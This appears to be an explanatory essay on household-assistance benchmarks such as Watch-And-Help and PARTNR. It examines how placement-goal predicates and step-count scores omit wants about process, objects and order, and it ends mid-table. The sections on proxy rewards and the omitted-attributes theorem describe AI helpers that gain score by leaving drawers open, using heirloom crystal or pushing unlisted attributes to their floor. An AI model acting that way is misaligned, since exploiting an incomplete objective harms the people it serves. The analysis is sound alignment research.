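# What object-placement goals leave out of what people want from a household helper

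## How do household benchmarks write down what a person wants?

A household assistance benchmark tests how well an AI system helps a person with chores, usually in a simulated home. Researchers use these benchmarks to compare AI helpers long before using them in real homes. To score a helper, researchers must write down what the person wants in a form that a program can check. This is often a short list of where things should end up, such as two plates and one wine glass on the dinner table. The helper scores higher the sooner everything on the list is in place.

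People at home want more than objects put in the right places. Someone may care which plates the helper takes out or what it does to the rest of the kitchen while getting them, or may have been looking forward to laying the table themselves. Whether a list of placements can include these wants depends on how researchers build the list and what they score.

### From a scene to a goal

Household simulators often store an apartment as a scene graph, a network in which each node is an object and each edge is a spatial relation between two objects. *Watch-And-Help* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2020) introduced one such simulator, VirtualHome-Social. Each node contains the object's class (such as plate or fridge), its physical state, its coordinates and an index number that stays the same for the whole episode. An edge might record that object 12, a plate, is on object 31, the dinner table.

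A goal predicate is a statement about objects, such as ON(plate, dinnertable), that the simulator can check against this graph and find true or false. A researcher can add a count to each predicate, so "ON(plate, dinnertable):2; ON(wineglass, dinnertable):1" means two plates and one wine glass on the dinner table. A placement goal is a set of these predicates with counts, nearly all of them about where objects end up.

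A predicate names classes of object, so any plate will do. In VirtualHome-Social, the planning software picks the specific plates. If the apartment holds plates 12 and 52, the planner turns the two required plates into ON(12, 31) and ON(52, 31) before fetching them. The index numbers are part of the plan, and the goal still refers only to "plate".

In *Rearrangement*, Batra, Chang and colleagues (2020) proposed a standard task for robots and simulated agents: bringing a physical environment into a specified state. A test designer can specify that state with geometry, a picture, a sentence or predicates, or by letting the agent look around the home while it is in the desired state. Predicates are precise, and a researcher can translate the other kinds of goal into them. But Batra and colleagues concede that predicates, though useful for systems, are not necessarily a natural interface for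 humans. They also take no stand on the states the environment passes through on the way to the goal.

Those intermediate states are part of the trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions. Suppose one helper takes two plates straight from the cupboard to the table, while another searches the bedroom first, leaves every drawer open, and then brings the same two plates. Their trajectories differ, but both meet the placement goal.

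A reward function is more general than a placement goal. It assigns a number to states or actions, ranking what can happen by how much the person wants it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines its reward function over the state of the world and the actions of both the human and the robot, so the number can depend on how something happened and who did it. A placement goal amounts to a simple reward function with one value when every predicate holds and another when any fails.

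An assistance game is a model in which a person and a helper act in the same world and share one reward function, which only the person knows at the start. So the helper has to use the person's actions to learn what they want while it is helping.

### Watch-And-Help

Puig and colleagues published Watch-And-Help in 2021 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. In the Watch stage, a helper, Bob, watches a person, Alice, carry out a household task once and has to work out her goal. In the Help stage, he works alongside her towards the same goal in a different apartment, with objects in other places. The goal can transfer because it refers to objects by class name, such as "plate", and not to a particular object like plate 12, which does not exist in the second apartment.

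Alice is normally planning software, though Puig and colleagues also ran trials with human players in the role. She sees only what is in the room she is in and outside closed containers. At every step she updates her beliefs about where things are, makes a new plan and carries out its first action, so she can adapt when Bob gets to the forks before her.

Her goals come from five activities:

| Activity | What the predicates can require | Predicate types |
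|---|---|---|
| Setting a dinner table | Plates, forks, water glasses, wine glasses on the dinner table | 4 |
| Putting away groceries | Cupcakes, pancakes, pound cakes, puddings, apples, juice, wine in the fridge | 7 |
| Preparing a meal | A coffee pot and the same seven kinds of food and drink on the dinner table | 8 |
| Washing dishes | Plates, forks, water glasses, wine glasses in the dishwasher | 4 |
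| Reading a book | Alice holds a book and sits on the sofa; cupcakes, puddings, apples, juice, wine on the coffee table | 7 |

There are 30 types of predicate, and a single goal uses between two and eight of them. The activity names describe more than the predicates require. For example, "washing dishes" is complete once the dishes are in the dishwasher, even if nobody switches it on, and "preparing a meal" involves no cooking.

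Of the 30 types, 28 are placements. The exceptions are HOLD(Alice, book) and SIT(Alice, sofa), both from the reading activity. They concern Alice's own body, and Bob cannot make her sit down by carrying objects. But like the placements, they describe a state that the simulator can look up.

A placement goal can express some of the differences in what people want, namely which kinds of object, how many, and in which place. Puig and colleagues point out that some people setting a table prefer water glasses and others prefer wine glasses, and they count the difference between the two predicates as a difference in preference. But a preference that is not among the 30 types cannot be expressed unless a researcher adds a predicate for it (the simulator supports more than the challenge uses).

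The menu of predicates also limits what Bob can learn by watching Alice. The goal inference model, which works out Alice's goal from the demonstration, is in effect 30 classifiers, each estimating the count for one predicate. On goals from a single activity, it reached a precision of 0.85 (the share of the predicates it named that were right) and a recall of 0.96 (the share of the right predicates that it named). Puig and colleagues also tested a model given only the last observation of the demonstration, which scored 0.79 and 0.75, and one given Alice's actions, which scored 0.99 on both. The trajectory therefore contains evidence about the goal that the final scene lacks, but the system uses it only to fill in a list about the final scene and doesn't record anything else the trajectory might reveal about Alice.

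### The three scores

An episode ends in success when all of Alice's predicates hold, or in failure after 250 steps. Puig and colleagues report three numbers.

The success rate is the share of episodes that end in success. Speedup compares the number of steps Alice needs alone with the number the pair needs together:

speedup = (steps alone ÷ steps with the helper) − 1

If Alice takes 100 steps alone and 80 with Bob, the speedup is 0.25. A speedup of 1 means Bob's help halved the time, and a negative speedup means Alice was slower with him than alone.

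The cumulative reward combines the two. Every step costs 0.004, and reaching the goal earns 1. Because the episode stops as soon as the goal holds, a success at step *T* comes to

*R* = 1 − 0.004*T*

A success at step 100 scores 0.6, and a success at the last permitted step scores 0. A failure loses 0.004 for each of the 250 steps and gains nothing, so it scores −1. There is no partial credit, so an episode that ends with one fork missing scores the same −1 as one in which nothing reached the table.

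All three scores depend only on whether the predicates hold and how many steps have passed. The training signal for the learned helpers is similar. Bob's high-level policy, which chooses what to work on next, receives a reward of +2 whenever a goal predicate becomes true and a penalty of 0.1 at each step. The +2 is the same whether Alice or Bob put the plate down.

Within those limits, the scores do detect bad help. When Puig and colleagues gave a capable helper a random goal instead of the inferred one, it often undid what Alice had just done, and such conflicts appeared in 40% of episodes. A milder case came from a harder test set, where each goal mixed two activities and the inference model did worse (precision 0.68, recall 0.64). Alice succeeded in 95.4% of those episodes alone but only 88.6% with the best helper, even though the average speedup was 0.21. The scores reflect a helper's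 mistakes about what is on the list, but not about wants that were never on it.

### Online Watch-And-Help

Few people would perform a whole chore first so that a helper could study it. *NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) removes the demonstration. In its Online Watch-And-Help, the helper has to infer the goal of the "main agent" during the task, while helping.

A neural network first compares the initial state of the home with the current one and proposes 20 possible goals. A planner then predicts what the main agent would do next under each goal. If the main agent does something that isn't in the plan predicted for a goal, the system discards that goal. The helper then looks for a step that is useful under many of the remaining goals. For example, if it is fairly sure that the goal involves plates but not which table they are for, it can hand them to the main agent.

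What the helper is trying to infer is again a set of predicates with counts. *NOPA* has five kinds of task:

| Task | Goal | Possible goals |
|---|---|---|
| Set table | 1 to 3 each of plates, forks and one kind of glass (water or wine), on the kitchen table or the coffee table | 12 |
| Load dishwasher | 3 to 7 objects, any mix of forks, plates, water glasses and wine glasses | 315 |
| Stock fridge | 3 to 7 objects, any mix of salmon, apples, cupcakes and puddings | 315 |
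| Prepare meal | 1 to 3 each of salmon, apples and one dessert (cupcake or pudding), on the kitchen table, the coffee table or the stove | 18 |
| Get snacks | One remote control, one condiment and one packet of chips on the coffee table | 1 |

Together these make 661 goals. Most come from the two large entries, which each include every way of choosing three to seven objects from four kinds. The helper can be uncertain about which objects the person needs, how many, and where they go. All 661 goals are about placing objects, and the book and the sofa no longer appear in them.

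The main score is speedup, with the same formula and 250-step limit. A helper that knew the true goal from the start reached 1.29, so the pair finished in less than half the time.

### The format in 2026

Researchers still use these tasks. In *MindZero*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to guess a person's goal from their actions and tested them on Online Watch-And-Help. Their best model, with about four billion parameters, gave a speedup of 19.1% (0.191 on the scale above). Gemini-3-Flash gave 17.7% and GPT-5.2 gave 9.4%, while a helper with random goals slowed the person down slightly.

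The prompt for these models states that the human is moving some objects to a target location and that the task is one of five types. The answer has to follow a template with 11 kinds of object and five places to put them. A large language model could describe many other things a person in a kitchen might want, but the template has no slot for them.

Seo, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *From Assumptions to Actions*, used Communicative Watch-And-Help, a variant of Watch-And-Help in which two agents know their common goal and can send each other messages. They list five goals, each of the form "put these things on or in that", and some include less than the original Watch-And-Help goals. "Prepare afternoon tea" calls for the same five kinds of food and drink as the original goal of reading on the sofa with snacks, but omits the reading and the sofa. Setting the dinner table now involves only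 plates and forks. Leaving out the glasses also removed the choice between water and wine, which Puig and colleagues had given as their example of a preference.

*CollabBench* (2026) builds on the same variant and gives the helper simulated partners with different personalities. It adds ratings of helpfulness, trustfulness and empathy to the efficiency scores, on the grounds that evaluations of language-model agents in games still rely mostly on measures such as game score and success rate. These ratings cover how the helper treats its partner, but the task the two share is still to find certain objects and put them somewhere.

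Class names also remain in use. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) tests agents on 200 problems in VirtualHome, the simulator that VirtualHome-Social was developed from, and gives them only the classes and relations in each goal, not the identities of particular objects.

Predicates can also describe things other than location. *TaskGround* (2026), which also uses VirtualHome, includes goals such as CLEAN(table) alongside ON(cup, table). It ties these goals to particular objects by index number and puts them in order, so that the helper wipes a dirty table before putting the cup on it.

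## What must be true of a person for a placement goal to capture their wants?

A placement goal captures everything a person wants from a helper only if the person doesn't care about anything the goal leaves out. The scores add the condition that waiting is the only thing the person minds. Together, the goals and scores of Watch-And-Help suit a person who meets seven conditions, and exceptions to each are common in ordinary homes.

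| What must be true of the person | Where it enters the benchmark | An exception |
|---|---|---|
| Only the final state counts | The scores depend on whether the predicates hold, and not on how they came to hold | A parent wants the hot dish carried in last, once the children are in their chairs. |
| Unlisted objects do not matter | No predicate mentions them | To make room for the plates, the helper sweeps a half-finished jigsaw off the table. |
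| Any object of a class will do | Predicates name classes | One of the mugs belonged to the person's late father, and nobody else drinks from it. |
| Nobody minds who acts | A predicate counts the same whoever made it true | The person promised the youngest child the job of putting out the forks. |
| Looking is free | Opening a drawer costs one step, like any other action | While hunting for a book, the helper opens the bedside drawer that holds a diary. |
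| The goal stays fixed | Each episode has one goal from the first step to the last | A guest cancels when the helper has already laid one of the two places. |
| Time is the only cost | Each step costs 0.004, and nothing else costs anything | The quickest helper makes enough noise to wake the baby. |

In Watch-And-Help, even a helper, Bob, that acts at random sometimes speeds Alice up. Puig and colleagues say this is mainly because when Bob opens a container, Alice can see what is in it and so finds the things she needs sooner.

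People at home do more than fetch things, so Watch-And-Help gives the planner for its simulated person, Alice, a rule that makes her close a container once she has finished with it. The paper reports that this brought her behavior closer to a real person's. But the rule is only part of her planner. No goal includes a closed cupboard, so a helper that stops to close one uses a step and gets no reward for it.

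### The faster helper and the better one

In an invented example, a person wants two plates and two wine glasses on the table, and would need 100 steps to put them there alone. With helper A, the table is ready after 60 steps, but helper A takes the glasses from the nearest cabinet, where the person keeps the crystal they inherited, and leaves five drawers open. The person prefers helper B, which walks past that cabinet to fetch the everyday glasses and closes each drawer, even though the table is ready only after 80 steps with its help.

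| | Steps | Cumulative reward | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 100 | 0.60 | 0 |
| With helper A | 60 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| With helper B | 80 | 0.68 | 0.25 |

Helper A wins on both measures, and on speedup it looks more than two and a half times as good.

A's reward is 0.08 higher than B's, which equals the penalty for 20 steps. A is therefore the better helper for someone who would rather put up with open drawers and crystal on the table than wait another 20 steps. For anyone who minds the mess more than that, B is the better helper. Someone who minds it more than waiting another 40 steps would have been better off with no help at all, since A's reward is only 0.16 higher than the reward for working alone. The scores would be the same for all these people. The person may also have to close the drawers afterwards, but the reward leaves out that work too, because the episode ended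 when the last glass reached the table.

### Outcomes that include how they came about

More predicates would fix this example. A researcher could require the drawers to be closed at the end and could specify the everyday glasses by their index numbers. A photograph of the kitchen after dinner was ready would show everything helper A did wrong, and a longer list of predicates can in principle include whatever a photograph shows. But the photograph would show nothing wrong if a third helper brought the right glasses, closed every drawer and finished in 50 steps, even if the person had been looking forward to laying the table themselves.

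In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), the economist Amartya Sen drew a distinction that applies here. A culmination outcome is only the final result, while a comprehensive outcome also includes the process that led to it, such as who did the choosing. In Sen's example, a guest at a garden party spots the most comfortable chair. The guest would be delighted if the host steered them to it, but won't rush to take it. The culmination outcome is the same whether the guest takes the chair or the host steers them to it, but the comprehensive outcomes differ.

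Sen holds that someone who chooses like this is still maximizing, but with preferences that depend partly on the process of choice. A reward function can therefore represent such wants in principle. The reward function in an assistance game can take account of who did what, so it could rank comprehensive outcomes. A placement goal can rank only culmination outcomes, and only by the parts of them that it lists.

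Sen's second reason why the act of choosing matters is that people sometimes have to choose before they have made up their minds. A helper fetching a glass has to pick one now, and the person may not have thought about which one they want. This doesn't happen in Watch-And-Help, because Alice's goal is complete before she starts acting.

The economics paper *Introducing Procedural Utility* (Frey, Benz and Stutzer, 2003) defines procedural utility as the well-being people get from the processes they live and act under, apart from what those processes produce. It traces this well-being to three psychological needs: autonomy (organizing one's own actions), relatedness (being respected and cared for by others) and competence (being capable and effective). In one of its opening examples, members of a university department agree with a decision but are unhappy because nobody consulted them about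 it.

Frey and colleagues accept that a good process is another outcome if "outcome" means anything a person values. But they say that economists in practice work with a much narrower set of outcomes, often money, and that a separate name for process helps them notice what they have been leaving out. The same applies to household benchmarks. A researcher could add a predicate for who laid the table, but Watch-And-Help has none.

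Much of the evidence comes from settings far removed from household help. Frey and colleagues describe a study of people and companies in court-ordered arbitration, in disputes over as much as $800,000. Whether the parties accepted the award depended partly on its size, but much more on whether they thought the procedure was fair. In a survey of more than 6,000 residents of Switzerland, people were more satisfied with life in cantons with stronger rights to vote on policy. Foreigners, who live under the resulting policies but cannot vote, gained about a third as much satisfaction as citizens. Frey and colleagues attribute most of the citizens' gain to the right to take part.

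Work is a closer comparison. In *Being Independent is a Great Thing*, Benz and Frey (2008) found that self-employed people get more satisfaction from their work than employees do, whatever their income or hours. Fuchs-Schündeln (2009) also found higher job satisfaction among the self-employed in *On preferences for being self-employed*, which used German reunification to study whether everyone has the same taste for independence. But the two kinds of job differ in ways no survey records, and Frey and colleagues concede that such comparisons can't hold outcomes perfectly constant.

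A laboratory experiment in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2013) comes nearer to doing so. A "principal" has the right to choose a project and how much effort to put into it. More effort costs more and raises the chance of success. The principal can keep this right or pass it to an "agent", and she states the lowest effort the agent must make for her to pass it on. At exactly that level, keeping the right and passing it on should be worth the same to her.

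Each option also amounts to a lottery between two sums of money. Later in the session, the experimenters show the principal both lotteries without saying whose choices produced them, and find out how much certain money each is worth to her. A principal who cared only about the payoffs would value them equally. On average, principals valued the lottery from delegating 16.7% more than the one from keeping control. They had required a better lottery before they would delegate, and the difference is what they were willing to pay to stay in charge.

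Most subjects put a positive value on control, and the result held across ten versions of the game. The value grew with the stakes and was also higher when the agent's interests were closer to the principal's. This suggests that people's wish to decide may not fade once a helper wants the same things they do. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) tested desires for power, independence from others and self-reliance as possible motives in experiments in France and Japan. Only the desire for self-reliance had a significant effect in either country.

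Researchers have begun to find something similar with AI systems. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of which everyday activities people would hand to AI, uses the term "experiential value" for what people get from taking part in an activity, beyond its result. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a negotiation experiment, the kind of help people preferred was not the kind that served them best. Those who preferred an AI that advised them over one that acted for them mostly said they wanted to keep full control. People gave these explanations in their own words, though, and some may reflect distrust of AI more than pleasure in deciding.

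Frey and colleagues treat procedural utility as something people can trade against money or results, so valuing process does not mean putting it above everything else. *Procedural and economic utilities in consequentialist choice* reports experiments on people who give up freedom of choice to limit a financial loss. Frey and colleagues also expect procedure to matter most where leaving is difficult, as in a lawsuit. A household helper is hard to place on that scale, because people cannot easily leave their own kitchen but many could switch the helper off.

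### When leaving something out does no harm

A goal can omit a want without loss if the omission never changes which behavior ranks highest. If the only wine glasses in the house are six identical ones from a supermarket, using the predicate "wineglass" instead of "glass 12" makes no difference. The same is true if the quickest way to lay the table is also the way the person likes best.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) sorts the errors in a reward by their effect on a system in training. The proxy reward is the one the system trains on, and the ground truth reward measures what people really want. The best-known harmful error occurs when a bad result *y*<sub>bad</sub> earns more proxy reward than the truly best result *y*★:

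*r*<sub>P</sub>(*y*<sub>bad</sub>) > *r*<sub>P</sub>(*y*★)

In the invented dinner, A's way of helping scores 0.76 and B's scores 0.68, so training on the score favors A's way even if B's is the best available.

The goal can do less obvious harm even when the better behavior scores higher. Suppose helper A needed 90 steps and scored 0.64, which is now lower than B's score. If 0.64 is still above the average score of a helper starting its training, that helper can get stuck in A's habits for a while before it finds B's.

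### The omitted-attributes theorem

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a mathematical model to study how bad it can be to leave something out of a goal. The state of the world is a list of *L* attributes, *s* = (*s*<sub>1</sub>, …, *s*<sub>L</sub>), and the person's utility *U*(*s*) rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so only states with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 are possible, where *C* also rises with every attribute. At the limit, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute *i* has a floor *b<sub>i</sub>*, the lowest value it can take.

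The robot receives a proxy utility instead of *U*. The proxy rises with only *J* of the attributes, where *J* is smaller than *L*. The robot changes the world gradually until the proxy is as high as it can go.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. The designer cares equally about ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, so utility is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy contains only revenue and engagement. To put numbers on it, suppose these two start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, with a floor of zero for all four:

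| | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Proxy utility | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Best point for the designer | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| Best point for the proxy | about 7.1 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The robot does some good at first. But the proxy is still rising when true utility peaks, so the robot keeps optimizing the proxy, and the designer ends up worse off than at the start.

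The paper's first theorem is that if the process settles at some state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its floor. Otherwise, the robot could lower a missing attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise a listed one, and get a higher proxy score, so the process could not have settled there. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that this need not be bad for the person, since the floor might be tolerable.

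The second theorem gives the conditions under which the result can be arbitrarily bad. For any level of utility *u*, maximizing the proxy brings the person's utility down to *u* or below if the lower bound on a missing attribute is low enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy if and only if, for each level of utility, the set of possible states at least that good is compact. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.

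Diminishing returns are the usual reason why the compactness condition would hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as

(∂*U*/∂*s<sub>i</sub>*) ÷ (∂*C*/∂*s<sub>i</sub>*)

or roughly how much utility the person gains by spending a little more of the available resources on that attribute. If sensitivity never rises and falls towards zero as the person gets more of each attribute, then the condition holds, given some technical restrictions on *U* and *C*. A robot that keeps adding to the listed attributes will eventually be giving up things the person values highly for things the person hardly values any more.

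### Does a home meet the conditions?

A home meets some of these conditions, because speed competes with other things people want there. Closing drawers takes steps, and so does walking past the crystal to the everyday glasses. The argument behind the first theorem carries over well. If closing a drawer takes a step and adds nothing to the score, the highest-scoring helper leaves it open unless it has a step to spare while the person finishes.

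But the reward from a placement goal does not keep rising as the theorem requires. Two plates on the table satisfy ON(plate, dinnertable):2, and a third adds no reward. Saving steps still increases the reward, but only down to the shortest possible route, and then the episode ends. Helper A therefore has a reason to neglect the drawers, but not to strip the house for more plates. The model also treats attributes as continuous quantities, whereas a glass is either whole or broken.

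The floors are lower for some wants than for others. Five open drawers are about as bad as untidiness gets in the invented dinner, and most people could tolerate that. A smashed heirloom or a diary that someone else has read is worse. Tests in a simulator provide little evidence about these cases. In Watch-And-Help, for example, the learned low-level policy picks from six types of action (open, close, grab, put, walk and follow), so a simulated Bob can't drop a glass. Because the floors differ, the theorem is most useful for deciding which omissions to worry about, namely wants that compete with speed and can go very badly wrong. It doesn't imply that a household helper with an incomplete goal will ruin its owner.

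The helper's capability also matters. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a proxy reward will bring about a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about what people want. It also shows that, however little information people can convey, there is some proxy with which a sufficiently limited agent improves on the status quo. A short list of placements may be fine for a machine that can only carry plates but is riskier for one that can find many more shortcuts.

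One of two remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is to make the robot keep every unlisted attribute as it was. Any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then a real gain, because nothing else has changed. This is difficult because the robot would have to avoid disturbing many things that nobody has listed for it, which is the problem of side effects.

The other remedy is to let the person change the proxy as they go, or switch the robot off. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because a robot that wrecks an unlisted attribute for a tiny gain could do the damage before anyone reacts. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the robot is efficient, meaning it lowers an unlisted attribute only when the listed ones benefit. If the person always lists the attributes with the highest current sensitivity, each short stretch of work leaves them better off. Combining the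 two remedies, with a suitable choice of list at each step, leads to the best possible state.

The second remedy also requires the robot to change the world slowly compared with how quickly the person can respond. Watch-And-Help instead rewards the robot for finishing quickly, and its rules don't let Alice change her goal when she sees an open drawer.

A third approach is to keep the helper close to a way of behaving that people already find acceptable, called the base policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a lower bound on how much the true reward improves over the base policy. The bound is the proxy reward minus a penalty for departing from that policy. In a home, the base policy might be how a considerate guest lays a table. The bound does not always guarantee an improvement, for example if the only better behavior is one the guest would never try. But optimizing it still prevents the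 helper from pursuing a higher proxy reward at the person's expense.

### What people said when they played Alice

Puig and colleagues also tested their helpers with real people. They first had 6 people control Alice on a screen, without a helper, in 30 of the test tasks. Two people did each task. The participants needed slightly fewer steps than the planning software that normally plays Alice, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.11).

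Then 12 other people did the same 30 tasks with a helper, in 90 trials. Each trial paired the player at random with one of three helpers: a planner, a hybrid that combined a learned policy with a planner, or a planner working towards a random goal. After each trial, the player rated the helper from 1 to 7 on how much it knew about the true goal, how helpful it was, and whether they would trust it to do its job.

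The ratings agreed with the scores, and the three helpers ranked in the same order as they had with the simulated Alice. From this, Puig and colleagues concluded that helping the software is generally comparable to helping real people.

The one exception was the helper with the random goal, which succeeded more often with people than with the simulated Alice. In one trial, Bob wanted a wine glass in the dishwasher and Alice wanted it on the dinner table. The simulated Alice got stuck in an endless loop with Bob over the glass. The human player left it alone, put everything else on the table, and came back for the glass at the end. The success rate went up because the player worked around a bad helper, but the score doesn't distinguish that from good help.

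The agreement between ratings and scores is good evidence about people who want what is on the list as soon as possible. Puig and colleagues put every player in that position by showing them the exact goal and telling them to finish as fast as they could. The players were not setting their own table for a real dinner, and any who would have liked to lay it slowly, or with particular glasses, had instructions to do otherwise.

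The same limit applies to a separate check of how lifelike the simulated Alice is, because the human players she was compared with had also been working to a list. Eight people watched videos of her and of those players, and rated from 1 to 5 how much each character behaved like a human with the same goal. Alice averaged 3.38 and the human players 3.72, which was not a significant difference.

*Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026), a review of the field, still describes Watch-And-Help as an important benchmark for practical mental reasoning, because a helper has to show that it understands a person by working with them. In the human trials, the helper had to understand a goal that the experimenters had written as a set of predicates. The first of the three rating questions asked how well the helper knew that goal, and none asked whether the player liked how the helper had pursued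 it.

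## Does it matter which object is used, how, and in what order?

Someone who wants a coffee may want it in their own mug. They may also want the helper to hold the mug by its handle, move quietly because a child is asleep, or wipe the table before putting the mug down. A placement goal such as ON(mug, table) leaves out which mug to use, how to bring it and what to do first.

Of the three, only the choice of object reliably shows in the final scene, where a researcher can check for "mug 12" instead of any mug. The final scene doesn't show how the helper gripped an object, and it often doesn't show the order in which the helper did things. If a helper puts a plate on a dirty table and then wipes around it, the simulator ends up with a clean table and a plate on it, just as it would if the helper had wiped first. A full dishwasher looks the same whether the plates or the glasses went in first,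 even if its owner always starts with the plates.

Adding more predicates about the final state cannot distinguish two trajectories that end in the same state (in Sen's terms, the same culmination outcome). To tell them apart, a researcher has to test the whole trajectory or make the state record what happened along the way.

### Writing order into a goal

Planning researchers had a notation for this long before the household benchmarks. PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is the standard language for planning problems in international competitions. Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, extended it with trajectory constraints, which apply to the whole sequence of states that a plan passes through. These are some of the main ones:

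| Constraint | What it requires |
|---|---|
| `(at end A)` | A is true in the last state |
| `(always A)` | A is true in every state |
| `(sometime A)` | A is true in at least one state |
| `(sometime-before A B)` | Whenever A is true, B was true in some earlier state |
| `(at-most-once A)` | A is true during no more than one unbroken stretch |

A placement goal needs only `at end`. The other operators can express wants that a placement goal cannot, such as a clean table before any plate goes on it:

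`(forall (?p - plate) (sometime-before (on ?p table) (clean table)))`

The condition that has to come first goes second in the brackets. A helper that wipes around the plates breaks this constraint, because the first plate arrives before the table has ever been clean. Another household want is that the dishwasher should never run while the baby sleeps:

`(always (imply (asleep baby) (not (running dishwasher))))`

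The constraints need careful wording. The table constraint only requires that the table was clean at some earlier time, so a table that was clean at breakfast and has been sticky since lunch still passes. The placement of "all" also changes what a constraint requires. Gerevini and Long contrast a plan in which all the blocks are on the table at the same moment with one in which each block is on the table at some moment. For a dinner party, this is the difference between four plates that are warm at the same time and four plates that were each warm at some point.

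People will often accept a broken constraint if keeping it takes too much work. PDDL3 therefore lets the user label a constraint as a preference and give it a weight, which is the penalty for breaking it. In the invented dinner, the faster helper took 60 steps and used the inherited crystal, while the slower one took 80 steps and left it alone. Suppose a plan's score is its number of steps, plus *w* if it breaks a preference against using the crystal, and lower scores are better. The two helpers then score 60 + *w* and 80, so the slower one does better whenever *w* is above 20. If the user writes a separate preference for each crystal glass, every glass the helper uses adds *w* to its score.

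Under this scheme, a constraint on order can have more weight than a goal. In one of Gerevini and Long's test problems, trucks buy goods at markets. The soft goals have weights of up to 12, and two constraints on which goods to store first have weights of 13. Gerevini and Long explain that these two constraints are exceptions, since achieving the goals generally matters more in this problem than how the plan achieves them.

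A preference in PDDL3 is either kept or broken, so running the dishwasher for one minute of the baby's nap carries the same penalty as running it throughout. The constraints also describe states, not actions. If the table is already clean, a helper satisfies the first constraint without wiping it, even if the user wants it wiped regardless. Gerevini and Long recognized that constraints on actions would be useful but left them out. *Planning with Qualitative Action-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL* adds them, with examples such as refueling a truck before driving it. A user could then require the helper to wipe the table. But requiring it to grip a mug by the handle would take a planner that treats the two ways of picking up the mug as different actions.

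### What can a reward on single states express?

Many helpers learn from a reward instead of following a written plan. The usual kind is a Markov reward, which can depend on the current state, the action and the next state, but not on anything earlier. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies which tasks such a reward can express. It considers tasks defined as a set of acceptable policies (rules for choosing an action in each state), a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. Its main theorem is that, for each definition, there are environments with tasks that no Markov reward can express.

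A simple example is the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is just the agent's position. Always going left or always going up is acceptable, but mixing the two is not. No Markov reward can make the four constant policies better than all the others. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) explains that if two policies are optimal, any policy that mixes their actions is optimal too.

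The same problem can come up at a dinner table. Suppose a host has blue plates and white plates and is happy with either color, as long as the two places match. The helper's state contains only which place it is laying. Let *b*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>1</sub> be the rewards for a blue and a white plate at the first place, and *b*<sub>2</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub> the rewards at the second. If both matching tables beat both mixed ones, the two matching totals added together must be larger than the two mixed totals added together:

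(*b*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub>) + (*w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>) > (*b*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>) + (*w*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub>)

Both sides contain the same four numbers, so this is impossible.

The difficulty disappears if the state also records the color of the first plate, because the reward for the second plate can then be 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) therefore describes the result of Abel and colleagues as a limit on rewards that are Markov in the same state space as the task. For wiping before setting, the only addition the state needs is whether the helper has wiped the table yet.

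In principle, the state could include the whole history, and a reward could then rank complete trajectories in any way the person likes. But Abel and colleagues warn that such rewards become very hard to learn as the history gets longer. Even with only six types of action, there are more than 10<sup>194</sup> possible sequences of 250 steps. Remembering only a few facts about the history adds far fewer states, since each yes-or-no fact at most doubles the number. But someone has to know which facts matter before training starts.

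The theorem is less of an obstacle to preferences about which object is used and how. A Markov reward can depend on the action, so it can penalize picking up the crystal, using the wrong grip, or moving noisily as each happens, without any memory. If a household reward leaves these preferences out, its designers could have included them.

Abel and colleagues also generated small random environments, most with four states and three actions, and sampled 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, a Markov reward could express some of these sets but not all of them, and the share it could express fell as the policies in a set became less alike. Because the tasks were random, this doesn't show how often the problem would arise with household chores. Another of their theorems, which applies more directly to homes, shows that a task can have a suitable reward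 in each of several environments even if no single reward suits them all. A reward that gives the right behavior in one kitchen may therefore have to change for the next.

### PARTNR's evaluation function

*PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024) applied whole-trajectory tests to household assistance on a large scale. It has 100,000 tasks for a person and a robot in 60 simulated houses, and each task comes with an instruction in ordinary English. Some tasks require a particular order, such as taking the candles off the dining table before bringing the plates. Each task has its own evaluation function, a short three-part program that receives every state of the simulation.

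A proposition is a goal predicate with its arguments filled in. An argument can be a list of objects, any of which will do, so for "bring a spoon" the list includes every spoon in the house. If the goal requires a particular spoon, the list contains only that one.

Dependencies control when the program checks a proposition. It can check only after another proposition has been true (`after_satisfied`), only after another has been true and then become false (`after_unsatisfied`), or only while another is true (`while_satisfied`).

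Constraints specify how the propositions must come true. One type sets the order in which they must do so. Another requires the same object in several propositions, for example so that the cup a helper fills is also the cup it brings to the table. A third requires a different object in each. The last type lists the propositions that must still hold at the end.

One of Chang and colleagues' examples is to take a ball and a bat to the kitchen, put them next to each other, and then move them to the closet. It has five propositions:

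| | Proposition | When the program checks it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The ball is in the kitchen | At every step |
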